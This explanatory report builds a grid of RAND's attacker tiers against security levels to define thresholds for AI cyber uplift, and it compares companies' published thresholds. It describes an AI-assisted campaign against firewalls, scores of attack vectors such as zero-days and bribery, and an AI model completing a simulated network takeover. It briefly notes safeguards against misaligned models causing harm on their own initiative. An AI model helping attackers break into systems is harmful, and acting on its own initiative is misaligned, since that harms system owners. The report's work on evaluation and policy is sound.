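# Attacker tiers and security levels as a two-axis template for AI cyber thresholds

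## What a two-axis cyber threshold is

A two-axis cyber threshold is a rule for deciding when an AI model gives too much help with cyberattacks. It specifies a class of attacker and a difficulty of target. A model crosses the threshold when attackers of that class can break into targets of that difficulty with the model's help but not without it.

A two-axis cyber threshold refines the capability threshold, which most large AI companies already have. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. These include filters that refuse certain requests, a halt to the model's release, and stronger protection of its weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run a copy). In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies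 of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine. Cyberattacks were one of the three dangers the policies covered most often, along with biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sets out three other kinds of threshold in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A compute threshold depends on how much computing power went into training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold depends on the estimated likelihood or severity of harm, which is closer to what people care about but very hard to estimate reliably. For an outcome threshold, a developer describes a particular attack and judges how much the AI would contribute to it. Capability thresholds are the usual compromise. A two-axis threshold is a capability threshold, but like an outcome threshold,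 it specifies the attacker and the target.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with an AI system over what the same attacker can achieve without it. If p₀ is the attacker's chance of breaking into a target without the AI and p₁ is the chance with it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀, and p₀ is the baseline. A beginner whose chance rises from 5% to 45% gains 40 percentage points. A veteran whose chance rises from 90% to 92% gains only two, even if the model gave both the same advice and the veteran is still much more dangerous. Uplift therefore can't be determined from a model's test scores alone, because it also depends on what the attacker could do without the model.

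The direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Amazon, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes uplift studies as comparing the abilities of a group that has the model with those of a group that does not. The word "uplift" is sometimes used more loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next, with no human attacker in the comparison.

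Keeping the control group free of AI is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, lists some of the ways this can fail. Search engines now mix AI output into their results, and participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. Either would tend to make the model look less helpful than it is. Where a trial is impractical, modellers can estimate the baseline instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) first estimates the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, and then estimates what AI adds.

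Developers must also choose a baseline for measuring how much a model helps an attacker. For biological weapons, according to METR, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Others compare a new model with AI systems already on the market. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object that this last choice lets intolerable risk gradually come to seem normal. Suppose each release adds 5 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, and a company has promised to act when a model adds 10. If the company compares each model only with its predecessor, it will never act, even though six releases will have raised the novice's chance by 30 points.

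### Why one axis is not enough

Suppose someone who has never broken into a computer wants to get into a server whose owner has skipped a year of security updates. He does not know where to begin on his own, but an AI model identifies a missing update, explains how to exploit the hole and corrects his mistakes, and he gets in. He then uses the same model against a bank that installs updates promptly, requires a second proof of identity at every login and employs people to watch its network, and he fails to get in.

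A claim about a model's hacking ability is incomplete unless it specifies both the attacker and the target. The model helps a novice hack the server but not hardened systems, though it might help an expert defeat those. "Helps a novice hack" therefore omits the target, and "defeats hardened systems" omits the attacker. Jackson and colleagues find this gap in the thresholds that AI companies have published. For example, a company may write of automated attacks on hardened targets without specifying whether a novice or an expert is using the model.

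The best experimental evidence for keeping both axes comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial they ran for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. They gave 157 people cybersecurity challenges in the form of three attack chains, each a series of linked steps ending in a break-in. Half of the participants had AI tools. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical training. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

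The same models therefore looked mildly worrying or nearly harmless depending on who used them and what they attacked, which a single average would have hidden. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so the gap between 18 and 5 is only suggestive.

The trial's results are also dated. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a follow-up to the trial, reports that people without cyber expertise can now solve the harder challenges too by using AI agents, which carry out the steps themselves. The trial's participants had chatbots to consult. The result changed for one kind of attacker against one kind of target, but the categories of attacker and target stayed the same, which is a large part of the appeal of fixing them in advance.

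A real campaign from early 2026 closely matches the example of the server and the bank. Amazon Web Services reported in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) that a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, had broken into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker had low-to-medium skill and relied on commercial AI services throughout to plan, write tools and choose commands. But the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward routes, and moved on from hardened networks to softer ones.

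The case is weaker evidence about uplift than about hardness, because nobody observed the same attacker working without AI. The baseline is Amazon's judgement that an operation on this scale would once have needed a larger and more skilled team.

### The grid

The two axes form a grid of attacker tiers against target hardness levels. An attacker tier is a class of attackers grouped by skill, people, time, money and access. Target hardness is how difficult a system is to break into, regardless of the value of what it holds. Each cell pairs one tier with one level. The small grid below has three tiers and three levels, with labels chosen only for illustration.

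| | Hardness 1: server without recent updates | Hardness 2: well-run company network | Hardness 3: well-defended bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tier 1: novice** | *diagonal* | defence outmatches attacker | defence far outmatches attacker |
| **Tier 2: criminal group** | attacker outmatches defence | *diagonal* | defence outmatches attacker |
| **Tier 3: state intelligence service** | attacker far outmatches defence | attacker outmatches defence | *diagonal* |

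The diagonal is the line of cells in which attacker and defence have the same number. In RAND's pairing of five attacker tiers with five security levels, the best-known scale of this kind, each security level will probably thwart the attacker tier of the same number, so the defence on the diagonal is just good enough. To the left of the diagonal, the attacker already has the advantage, and AI can add little to the chance of getting in. On the diagonal and to its right, the attacker ought to fail, so a model that lets the attacker succeed there has made a difference.

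A threshold on this grid specifies a set of cells and an amount of change. For example, a threshold might be that the model gives a novice an even chance against a well-run company network. That pairing is the top middle cell of the table. Without AI, only the state intelligence service in the bottom row outmatches that network, so an even chance would be a large gain for a novice.

A target's hardness is separate from its importance. A water utility can be vital to a city and easy to break into, while a hobbyist with nothing worth stealing may run a machine that very few people could get into.

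Hardness and importance also enter the calculation of risk separately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. Hardness affects P and importance affects h. AI could raise any of the three, and the harm it adds is the total with AI minus the total without it.

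A grid of success rates measures only P, which is a limitation. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. The firewall campaign looks mostly like throughput uplift. A criminal who could already guess a weak password used AI to try devices all over the world, and his chance of getting into any one device may hardly have changed.

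### Ways in, and ways of testing

An attack vector is a distinct way to get into a system or closer to what it protects. In the firewall campaign, the vector was a login page that owners had left open to the internet, protected only by a weak password. Most systems have several vectors, and an attacker needs only one that works.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker has not yet learned of or fixed. Because no fix exists, a zero-day can let an attacker into even a fully updated system. Zero-days have been scarce, since finding one can take months of expert research, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out. The firewall attacker had no zero-days. His notes listed flaws that researchers had catalogued years earlier, and the owners of several targets had already patched them. Zero-days matter so much to the grid because a model that finds them cheaply could let weak attackers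 succeed in right-hand columns that had been closed to them.

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. It is closer to a real operation than a capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle solved by exploiting a planted weakness to retrieve hidden text. One range, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps.

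AISI's range had no active defenders, meaning people or systems that notice an attack in progress and respond to it. AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company, and it gave the model network access from the start. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test therefore provides evidence only for the left-hand side of the grid.

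### Who would use a grid

A developer could use a two-axis template to state its own threshold. Many companies now promise to act when a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, or when it can defeat "state of the art" security, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that the industry has not agreed on what these words mean. A company that names specific cells, each pairing an attacker tier with a security level, has to specify both the uplift and the security it means.

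An auditor instead needs to check the company's claim from outside. Anterola and colleagues observe that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so third parties struggle to verify that a model has crossed a threshold or to compare thresholds across companies. They also expect a company with weak or vague thresholds to put pressure on its competitors to loosen theirs. A shared grid would at least let an auditor see when one company acts at a lower cell than another.

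Regulators have started to require thresholds but leave the choice of tiers to developers. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A regulator that wanted comparable thresholds could ask developers to define them on a common grid.

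RAND's scale and the companies' existing wording provide material to start from. The work of building a grid and using it then falls into five steps:

1. Grade the attackers, so that two people sorting the same criminal group would put it in the same tier.
2. Grade the targets by how hard they are to enter, leaving aside what they are worth.
3. Estimate the chance of success in each cell, without AI and with it.
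4. Decide which cells mark danger, and how large a rise in them should trigger safeguards.
5. Test a model to find out which of those cells it has reached.

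## How RAND pairs five attacker tiers with five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, grades both the attackers who might steal the weights of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, and the defences against them. A thief who gets the weights avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and can run such a model for less than a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can also ignore the developer's restrictions. By the time RAND published the report, at least one leading model had already leaked and could not be recalled.

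RAND created the two scales to give companies and policymakers a common way to discuss which attackers a given set of defences would keep out, not to measure how much AI helps hackers. The scales therefore rest on assumptions about model weights and theft that matter when they are used for another purpose.

### The five attacker tiers

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC). Each tier describes a team and its resources, and an operation belongs to the lowest tier whose team is at least roughly as capable.

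| Tier | People | Time and budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1**, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| **OC2**, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
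| **OC3**, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months, up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| **OC4**, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
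| **OC5**, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the resources of a state | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

Infrastructure here means what an attacker already has from earlier work, such as servers and tools. The tier names are only illustrations, and RAND's description of the team takes precedence if the two conflict. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5.

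The tiers grade operations, so the same group can appear in several. An experienced hacker who sends the same attack to thousands of addresses is running an OC1 operation. A capable gang that spends a little effort on a target of no special interest is running an OC2 operation, but may reach OC3 when it devotes months to one company. RAND estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. As a rough check on the scale of state activity, RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

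RAND also stipulates that each tier has all the capacities of the tiers below it. This puts the tiers on a single scale, but OC3 fits it awkwardly. A lone disgruntled employee with a password has little in common with ten professional criminals who have to get in from outside. RAND put them together because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. OC3 therefore groups attackers by the investment needed to stop them as well as by their capabilities.

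### The five security levels

For each security level (SL), RAND describes a benchmark system made up of the measures its experts thought would be the minimum needed to stop the attacker tier with the same number.

| Level | What the system can do | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication; logs of who accessed what; fairly frequent software updates |
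| **SL2** | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; physical security keys for sensitive actions; compulsory reviews by outsiders |
| **SL3** | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent security layers |
| **SL4** | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave; encryption of the weights even while a processor is using them; four independent layers |
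| **SL5** | "Could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has everything from SL1 and SL2. RAND says a system can "likely" thwart the paired attacker tier at SL1 through SL4, but uses the weaker "plausibly" for SL5. It does not give a percentage for "likely" at any level. According to RAND, nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

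Each level has both an outcome and a checklist, and a company can meet one without the other. A company might complete the SL3 checklist but leave an old copy of its weights on a poorly protected machine, where a criminal group can take it. Another company might keep the same criminals out with different measures. RAND warns that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL2 benchmark omits insiders from its threat model, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

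Some security measures work only because of what they protect. Frontier model weights take up terabytes, so a cap on outgoing data could make them very slow to copy. The same cap might not help protect a customer database or a pumping station's controls, which is one reason to doubt that the levels apply unchanged to ordinary targets.

### Scoring the attack vectors

RAND built the pairing from interviews with 32 experts and from academic papers, government documents and security reports. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at such companies, six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry and two were experts on insider threats.

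The researchers used these sources to compile 38 attack vectors in nine categories. The list covers familiar hacking methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting outdated software, as well as bribery, wiretaps, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. The researchers included most vectors because there were documented cases of their use. They included several attacks specific to AI because a majority of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, and a few vectors because several experts testified that such attacks had happened in secret.

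The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each attacker tier. RAND circulated draft scores, took corrections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought wrong. The final numbers are a rounded "center of mass" of opinion, not a strict average. RAND also discarded opinions that documented cases contradicted, such as a claim that a tier could not carry out an attack it had already carried out.

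Each score stands for a range of probabilities:

| Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 20% |
| 2 | 20–40% |
| 3 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 60–80% |
| 5 | more than 80% |

Each score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against a single target. An operation succeeds if it directly helps the attacker get to the weights, even if several more steps remain. RAND's estimate combines three conditions: the target has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to, given the cost and risk. Unwillingness presumably explains some of the lowest scores. Military takeover of the building scores only 2 for OC5, although a powerful state could surely seize an office.

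### From scores to security levels

RAND introduces a defence against an attack vector at the lowest security level whose matching attacker tier scores above 1 on that vector, meaning the attacker has more than a 20% chance of success. The last column below applies this rule to five vectors.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defence enters at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that has a fix the owner has not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
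| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribing or recruiting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Reading signals that leak from equipment, such as radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Even an amateur has a 40–60% chance of exploiting software that nobody has updated, because freely available toolkits let people with very little expertise scan for known flaws. Around the time of the report, automated scans found known problems on about 40% of websites. The rule therefore puts a defence at SL1, which calls for moderately frequent updates. As attackers improve, the requirement tightens to frequent updates at SL2 and very frequent ones at SL3. Careful companies are also breached this way. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer,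 and a fix had been available for more than two years.

With a single zero-day, an OC2 attacker has a 20–40% chance and an OC3 group has a 60–80% chance. The rule puts the first defence at SL2, and the SL2 benchmark includes a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. The heavier measure comes at SL3, where RAND says a defender has to assume that some attackers already hold zero-days, so the system needs two independent layers to keep a single unknown flaw from exposing the weights. The scores alone would not have produced that requirement, and RAND says the benchmarks also draw on further expert judgement and are not directly implied by the scores.

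The score for bribery rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3. This is partly because OC3's budget is a hundred times larger, and probably also because the tier includes people who already work at the company. SL3 therefore adds an insider-threat programme and tighter limits on who can access the weights.

The same rule places ten of the 38 vectors at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one at SL5. SL3 therefore adds the most for a defender to worry about, with wiretaps, extortion and direct physical access all becoming feasible there. In its text, RAND counts eight vectors that only OC4 or OC5 could manage, but its table lists nine, including the military takeover.

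One weakness of the rule is its 20% cut-off, because a technique that scores 1 can still have a real chance of success. Suppose a single OC2 operation has a 10% chance of succeeding with some technique, and ten independent groups try it on the same company. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall likelihood, but its rule applies to one operation at a time. The scores for separate vectors also don't measure how well an attacker can chain them together, which RAND leaves to the experts' judgement when it sets the levels.

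### Which cells of the grid RAND fills

For all these scores, RAND assumes the victim is an average technology company with only widely available security, equivalent to SL1. The one exception is that if an attack targets a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the company has that defence.

RAND has scored one column of a grid with attacker tiers as rows and security levels as columns. Its definitions of the levels cover the diagonal, where each level is paired with the attacker tier of the same number.

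| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | scored, defined | implied | implied | implied | implied |
| **OC2** | scored | defined | implied | implied | implied |
| **OC3** | scored | empty | defined | implied | implied |
| **OC4** | scored | empty | empty | defined | implied |
| **OC5** | scored | empty | empty | empty | defined |

"Defined" means that the level, by definition, will likely (at SL5, plausibly) thwart that tier. The cells to the right of the diagonal follow from these definitions because levels are cumulative and tiers are nested, so a defence that stops a criminal syndicate should stop an amateur at least as well. But this gives only an ordering. RAND offers no probability of success for an amateur attacking an SL3 system, and a cyber threshold needs that kind of number. Six cells to the left of the diagonal have neither a number nor a definition.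 For example, RAND's report gives no way to tell how an OC4 agency would fare against an SL3 company, beyond the fact that SL3 was not built to stop it.

Even the scored column gives only the chance of getting closer to the weights, while a grid needs the chance that the whole theft succeeds. RAND defines SL1 as likely to thwart amateurs, yet against a company at about SL1 an amateur scores 3 on three vectors: outdated software, social engineering (tricking people into handing over access) and exposed passwords. If those three were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be between 78% and 94%. The scores are still compatible with the definition, because an amateur may well steal a login and then get stuck.

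RAND's estimate for each vector already takes into account whether the attacker can carry out the attacks that have to come first. Filling the gap by multiplying scores along a chain of steps would therefore count the early steps twice.

RAND is also inconsistent about which attacker the scores describe. A note under the table refers to a "single arbitrary actor" from the tier. But according to the explanation of the scores, whose definitions the experts received, each score represents the tier's most capable member for that attack. This affects how uplift is measured. Suppose the best OC3 group has a 70% chance of success with some technique and a typical one has 30%. An AI model that raises the typical group to 70% has added 40 percentage points, but it appears to have added nothing when compared with a table that records only the best group. If RAND's scores describe the most capable member,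 they would overstate the baseline for most of the tier and understate the uplift.

The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly, including social engineering, password guessing and several attacks on AI software. Later sections cover how AI has affected the tiers since then and how to put numbers in the other cells.

### Where the experts agreed

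The experts largely agreed on what the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3, could do, but their views of OC4 and OC5 were far apart. They differed little over ordinary hacking and a great deal over spying, physical entry and compromised suppliers. Leaked signals and a large stock of zero-days were especially contentious. Most experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

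The experts' disagreement also grew with the security level. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they argued about details, with some wanting slightly stricter measures and others slightly looser ones. At SL4 and SL5 the disagreement was fundamental. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, and others called such a large reduction unnecessary or infeasible.

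Part of the reason is surely a lack of public evidence. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates of state capability based on detected attacks will be too low. Cost estimates can also understate what states can do. An outsider might price a flaw in a popular browser at $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

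An AI threshold has the firmest baseline when it covers novices and ordinary criminals, whose numbers could also grow most if AI made hacking easy. A threshold for help to an intelligence agency would rest on estimates that RAND's experts could not agree on.

### The 2026 extension to algorithmic insights

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to something much harder to protect, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These ideas are valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of them can be explained in a short conversation. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone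 call.

The new report keeps the 2024 attacker tiers unchanged and adds a parallel scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each of these adds measures to the weight security level of the same number. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. A security level therefore describes how well a company protects one asset, and a single number for the whole company can be misleading.

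Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors and describe 38 of them as inherited. The other six reflect how ideas spread, and include coaxing information out of staff, the risk from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 38 don't exactly match the earlier list, though, because password guessing has been dropped and seduction has been added without being counted among the six.

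Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and the researchers also interviewed eight experts. This time the participants gave yes-or-no judgements on whether an attack was feasible and whether defences could mitigate it. The researchers added up the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and calculated gap scores, which compare an attacker's perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences. If the participants rated an OC3 group's capability at 4 for some attack and the protection at ISL3 at only 2, the researchers would have reason to strengthen ISL3. A gap in the other direction would suggest that ISL3 was stricter than necessary.

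Gap scores are an improvement in one respect, because they test whether the defences at each level match the attacker with the same number instead of assuming it. But the scores come from votes, so they are not probabilities. If all twenty experts think that an attack works one time in three, all twenty may call it feasible, and it would get the top score. A 4 in the 2026 study therefore need not mean the 60–80% chance that it meant in 2024. The scores are also hard to recheck. The text refers readers to Appendix D for the full set, but that appendix is about dividing up information, and the list of tables has no entry for them.

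In RAND's 2024 results, the first panel gave amateurs a score of 1 for attacks through outside code that a company builds into its own software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that such attacks scored highly for every tier, amateurs included. Amateurs may have become more capable, or open-source software may have become easier to poison. The new question, panel or scoring method could also explain the change, and the published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

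Protecting ideas depends mostly on limiting who knows them. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. ISL3 adds formal groups enforced by software, ISL4 gives each group separate encryption keys, and at ISL5 anyone in one of the most sensitive groups works only in that group. ISL5 might also require employees to live on site. In the second study, too, experts disagreed about the upper levels. Those with a conventional cybersecurity background doubted that soundproofing and signal-shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential against states.

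### The levels as security goals

Both RAND reports leave organisations to decide which security level to aim for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their framework describes what a company would probably need to do if it wanted to protect a given insight from a given attacker. In 2024, RAND pointed to the safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had published the year before, which tied safety requirements to a model's capabilities. Such policies often named the attackers a company should keep out but did not yet set out concrete security measures. RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint for those measures.

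Later work has treated the levels as goals, especially SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, proposes a national effort to bring American AI systems up to that level. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* began to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centres, crediting the term to RAND. The numbers have also become everyday vocabulary. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker assumes that most of the audience has read the RAND report and sums up SL5 as being the priority target of a nation state. Strictly, that describes the attacker, OC5. The slip is natural because the two scales share their numbers, but it could cause confusion on a grid, where the level and the tier can differ, as when an SL5 system faces an amateur or an SL1 system faces a state.

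A company's promise to reach SL3, like the level itself, can be read in two ways. It could mean that criminal syndicates would probably fail to steal the weights, which is hard for an outsider to check. It could also mean that the company has carried out the measures on RAND's 2024 list, which is easier to check, but those measures may no longer keep the syndicates out.

A promise of this kind also covers only the company's own weights. RAND excluded misuse through a developer's ordinary paid service from its scope, so a company could secure its weights at SL4 and still sell access to a model that helps amateurs break into other people's networks.

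## What published AI cyber thresholds say about attacker and target

AI companies set cyber thresholds for models that help people break into someone else's systems. RAND's attacker tiers and security levels are still useful for assessing these thresholds. One can check whether each published threshold specifies an attacker tier and a security level, and note what is missing.

Companies revise these policies, so the dates of the wordings matter. OpenAI's High and Critical levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the company was still using the Critical level in November 2026. Its Tier 2 comes from a later document about legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The entries for Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft follow a Frontier Model Forum collection published in February 2026. Jackson and colleagues collected the entries for G42, a technology group in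 Abu Dhabi, and Magic, an American start-up, in January 2026. Anthropic's entry reflects its February 2026 policy, as Anterola and colleagues reported it in July.

| Threshold | Attacker | Target | What the company leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, High** | None | "Reasonably hardened targets" | What counts as reasonably hardened |
| **OpenAI, Critical** | None; a person supplies at most a goal | "Hardened real-world critical systems" | What counts as hardened; how many systems are "many" |
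| **OpenAI, Tier 2** | "Small organizations" | "Reasonably hardened targets" | The organisation's skill and budget; hardness |
| **Google DeepMind, uplift level 1** | None | None | Both axes, and the size of "severe" harm |
| **Amazon** | "Moderately skilled actor" | None; the flaws found must be new and "high-value" | Time and money; hardness |
| **Meta, Cyber 1** | None; the attack is automatic | Corporate network protected by best practice | Which practices; whether anyone is watching the network |
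| **Meta, Cyber 2** | None; the attack is automatic | Popular software built to best practice | Which software; which practices |
| **Microsoft, High** | Low-to-medium skill | Critical infrastructure, as an example | Hardness; how much uplift is "meaningful" |
| **Microsoft, Critical (novice)** | Low skill | None; "major vulnerabilities" | Hardness |
| **Microsoft, Critical (expert)** | "Well-resourced and expert actor" | "Hardened targets" | What counts as hardened |
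| **G42** | None | "Unsecured or secured targets" | Hardness, because the phrase covers every system |
| **Magic (student)** | Talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing | Critical infrastructure | Hardness |
| **Anthropic** | No cyber threshold in its safety policy since February 2026 | – | – |

Of these entries, only OpenAI's Tier 2 and the expert half of Microsoft's Critical level pair a kind of attacker with a degree of target hardness. Even those don't fit in a single cell, because OpenAI does not say how capable the small organisations are and neither company says how hard a hardened target is.

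### Who the attacker is

Amazon is fairly specific about the attacker's skill. Its moderately skilled actor might be someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking, which is probably OC1 on RAND's scale, though a good student might reach OC2. But Amazon doesn't specify the attacker's time or budget, so the student could have a weekend or a year. Amazon also measures uplift against other publicly available research and tools. If those include rival AI models, the threshold becomes harder to reach each time a competitor releases a better one.

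Magic describes its attacker in much more detail. One part of its threshold covers a malicious computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million to spend on computing, gains a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. RAND has no tier for this person, whose skill is roughly OC1 but whose time and budget fit OC3. RAND could let money and skill rise together because attackers mostly spent the money on skilled people. An attacker with a capable AI model can spend it on computing instead, so a grid for AI threats may need to rate money and skill separately.

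Microsoft describes attackers at three levels. At Medium, the model helps a low-skilled person with phishing and simple impersonation by automating parts of the preparation. At High, it gives a low-to-medium skilled person meaningful uplift with highly disruptive attacks. A model reaches Critical if it helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or if it enables an expert with ample resources to carry out new strategies against hardened targets.

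These policies rarely mention experts. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that company frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-funded groups might use AI, although such groups could do the most harm. It suggests that these groups may gain less from AI in the short term and pay more attention to international norms. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither settles whether a model would let a state agency break into the few systems that now keep it out, the bottom right-hand corner of the grid. Jackson and colleagues warn that a company can underestimate a model's danger if it tests the model without experts in mind.

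OpenAI, Meta and G42 mostly leave out the human attacker and describe what the model does by itself. For example, OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack "given only a high level desired goal". Anybody can supply a goal, so even the weakest attacker who can pay for such a model could use it, which puts it in the OC1 row of the grid. Leaving out the attacker is therefore not necessarily an oversight.

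This reading fails when there is no human attacker, because RAND's tiers only cover people. At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own initiative, before any large-scale use inside the company.

The skill of the model is also easy to confuse with the skill of its user. Meta treats a model as capable of its Cyber 1 attack if the model can reliably solve complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. The person using that model might still be a beginner, which is the case most people worry about. Jackson and colleagues list Meta and Google DeepMind among the companies concerned with highly skilled attackers, but neither company mentions the attacker's skill in the thresholds they reproduce.

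### How hard the target is

OpenAI describes targets as "reasonably hardened" in its High threshold and "hardened" in its Critical threshold, but does not define either term alongside the thresholds. A reader using RAND's scale could defend any level from SL1, whose basic measures many people would call reasonable, to SL3.

The security level assumed for the target makes a large difference. Suppose a model lets a single professional hacker (OC2) break into a reasonably hardened company. If the company is at SL1, the hacker already had the advantage and the model may have added little. If it is at SL3, the model has let one person beat defences meant to stop a criminal syndicate.

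Meta's network threshold has the same problem even though Meta gives examples. Its Cyber 1 network is "fully patched" and uses multifactor authentication, but RAND puts multifactor authentication at SL1 and very frequent updates at SL3. Meta's scenario for the threshold refers to "state of the art security best practices", which suggests SL3 or higher. Meta makes the scenario more concrete by requiring that the automated attack cost significantly less than the same service on the black market or take little time.

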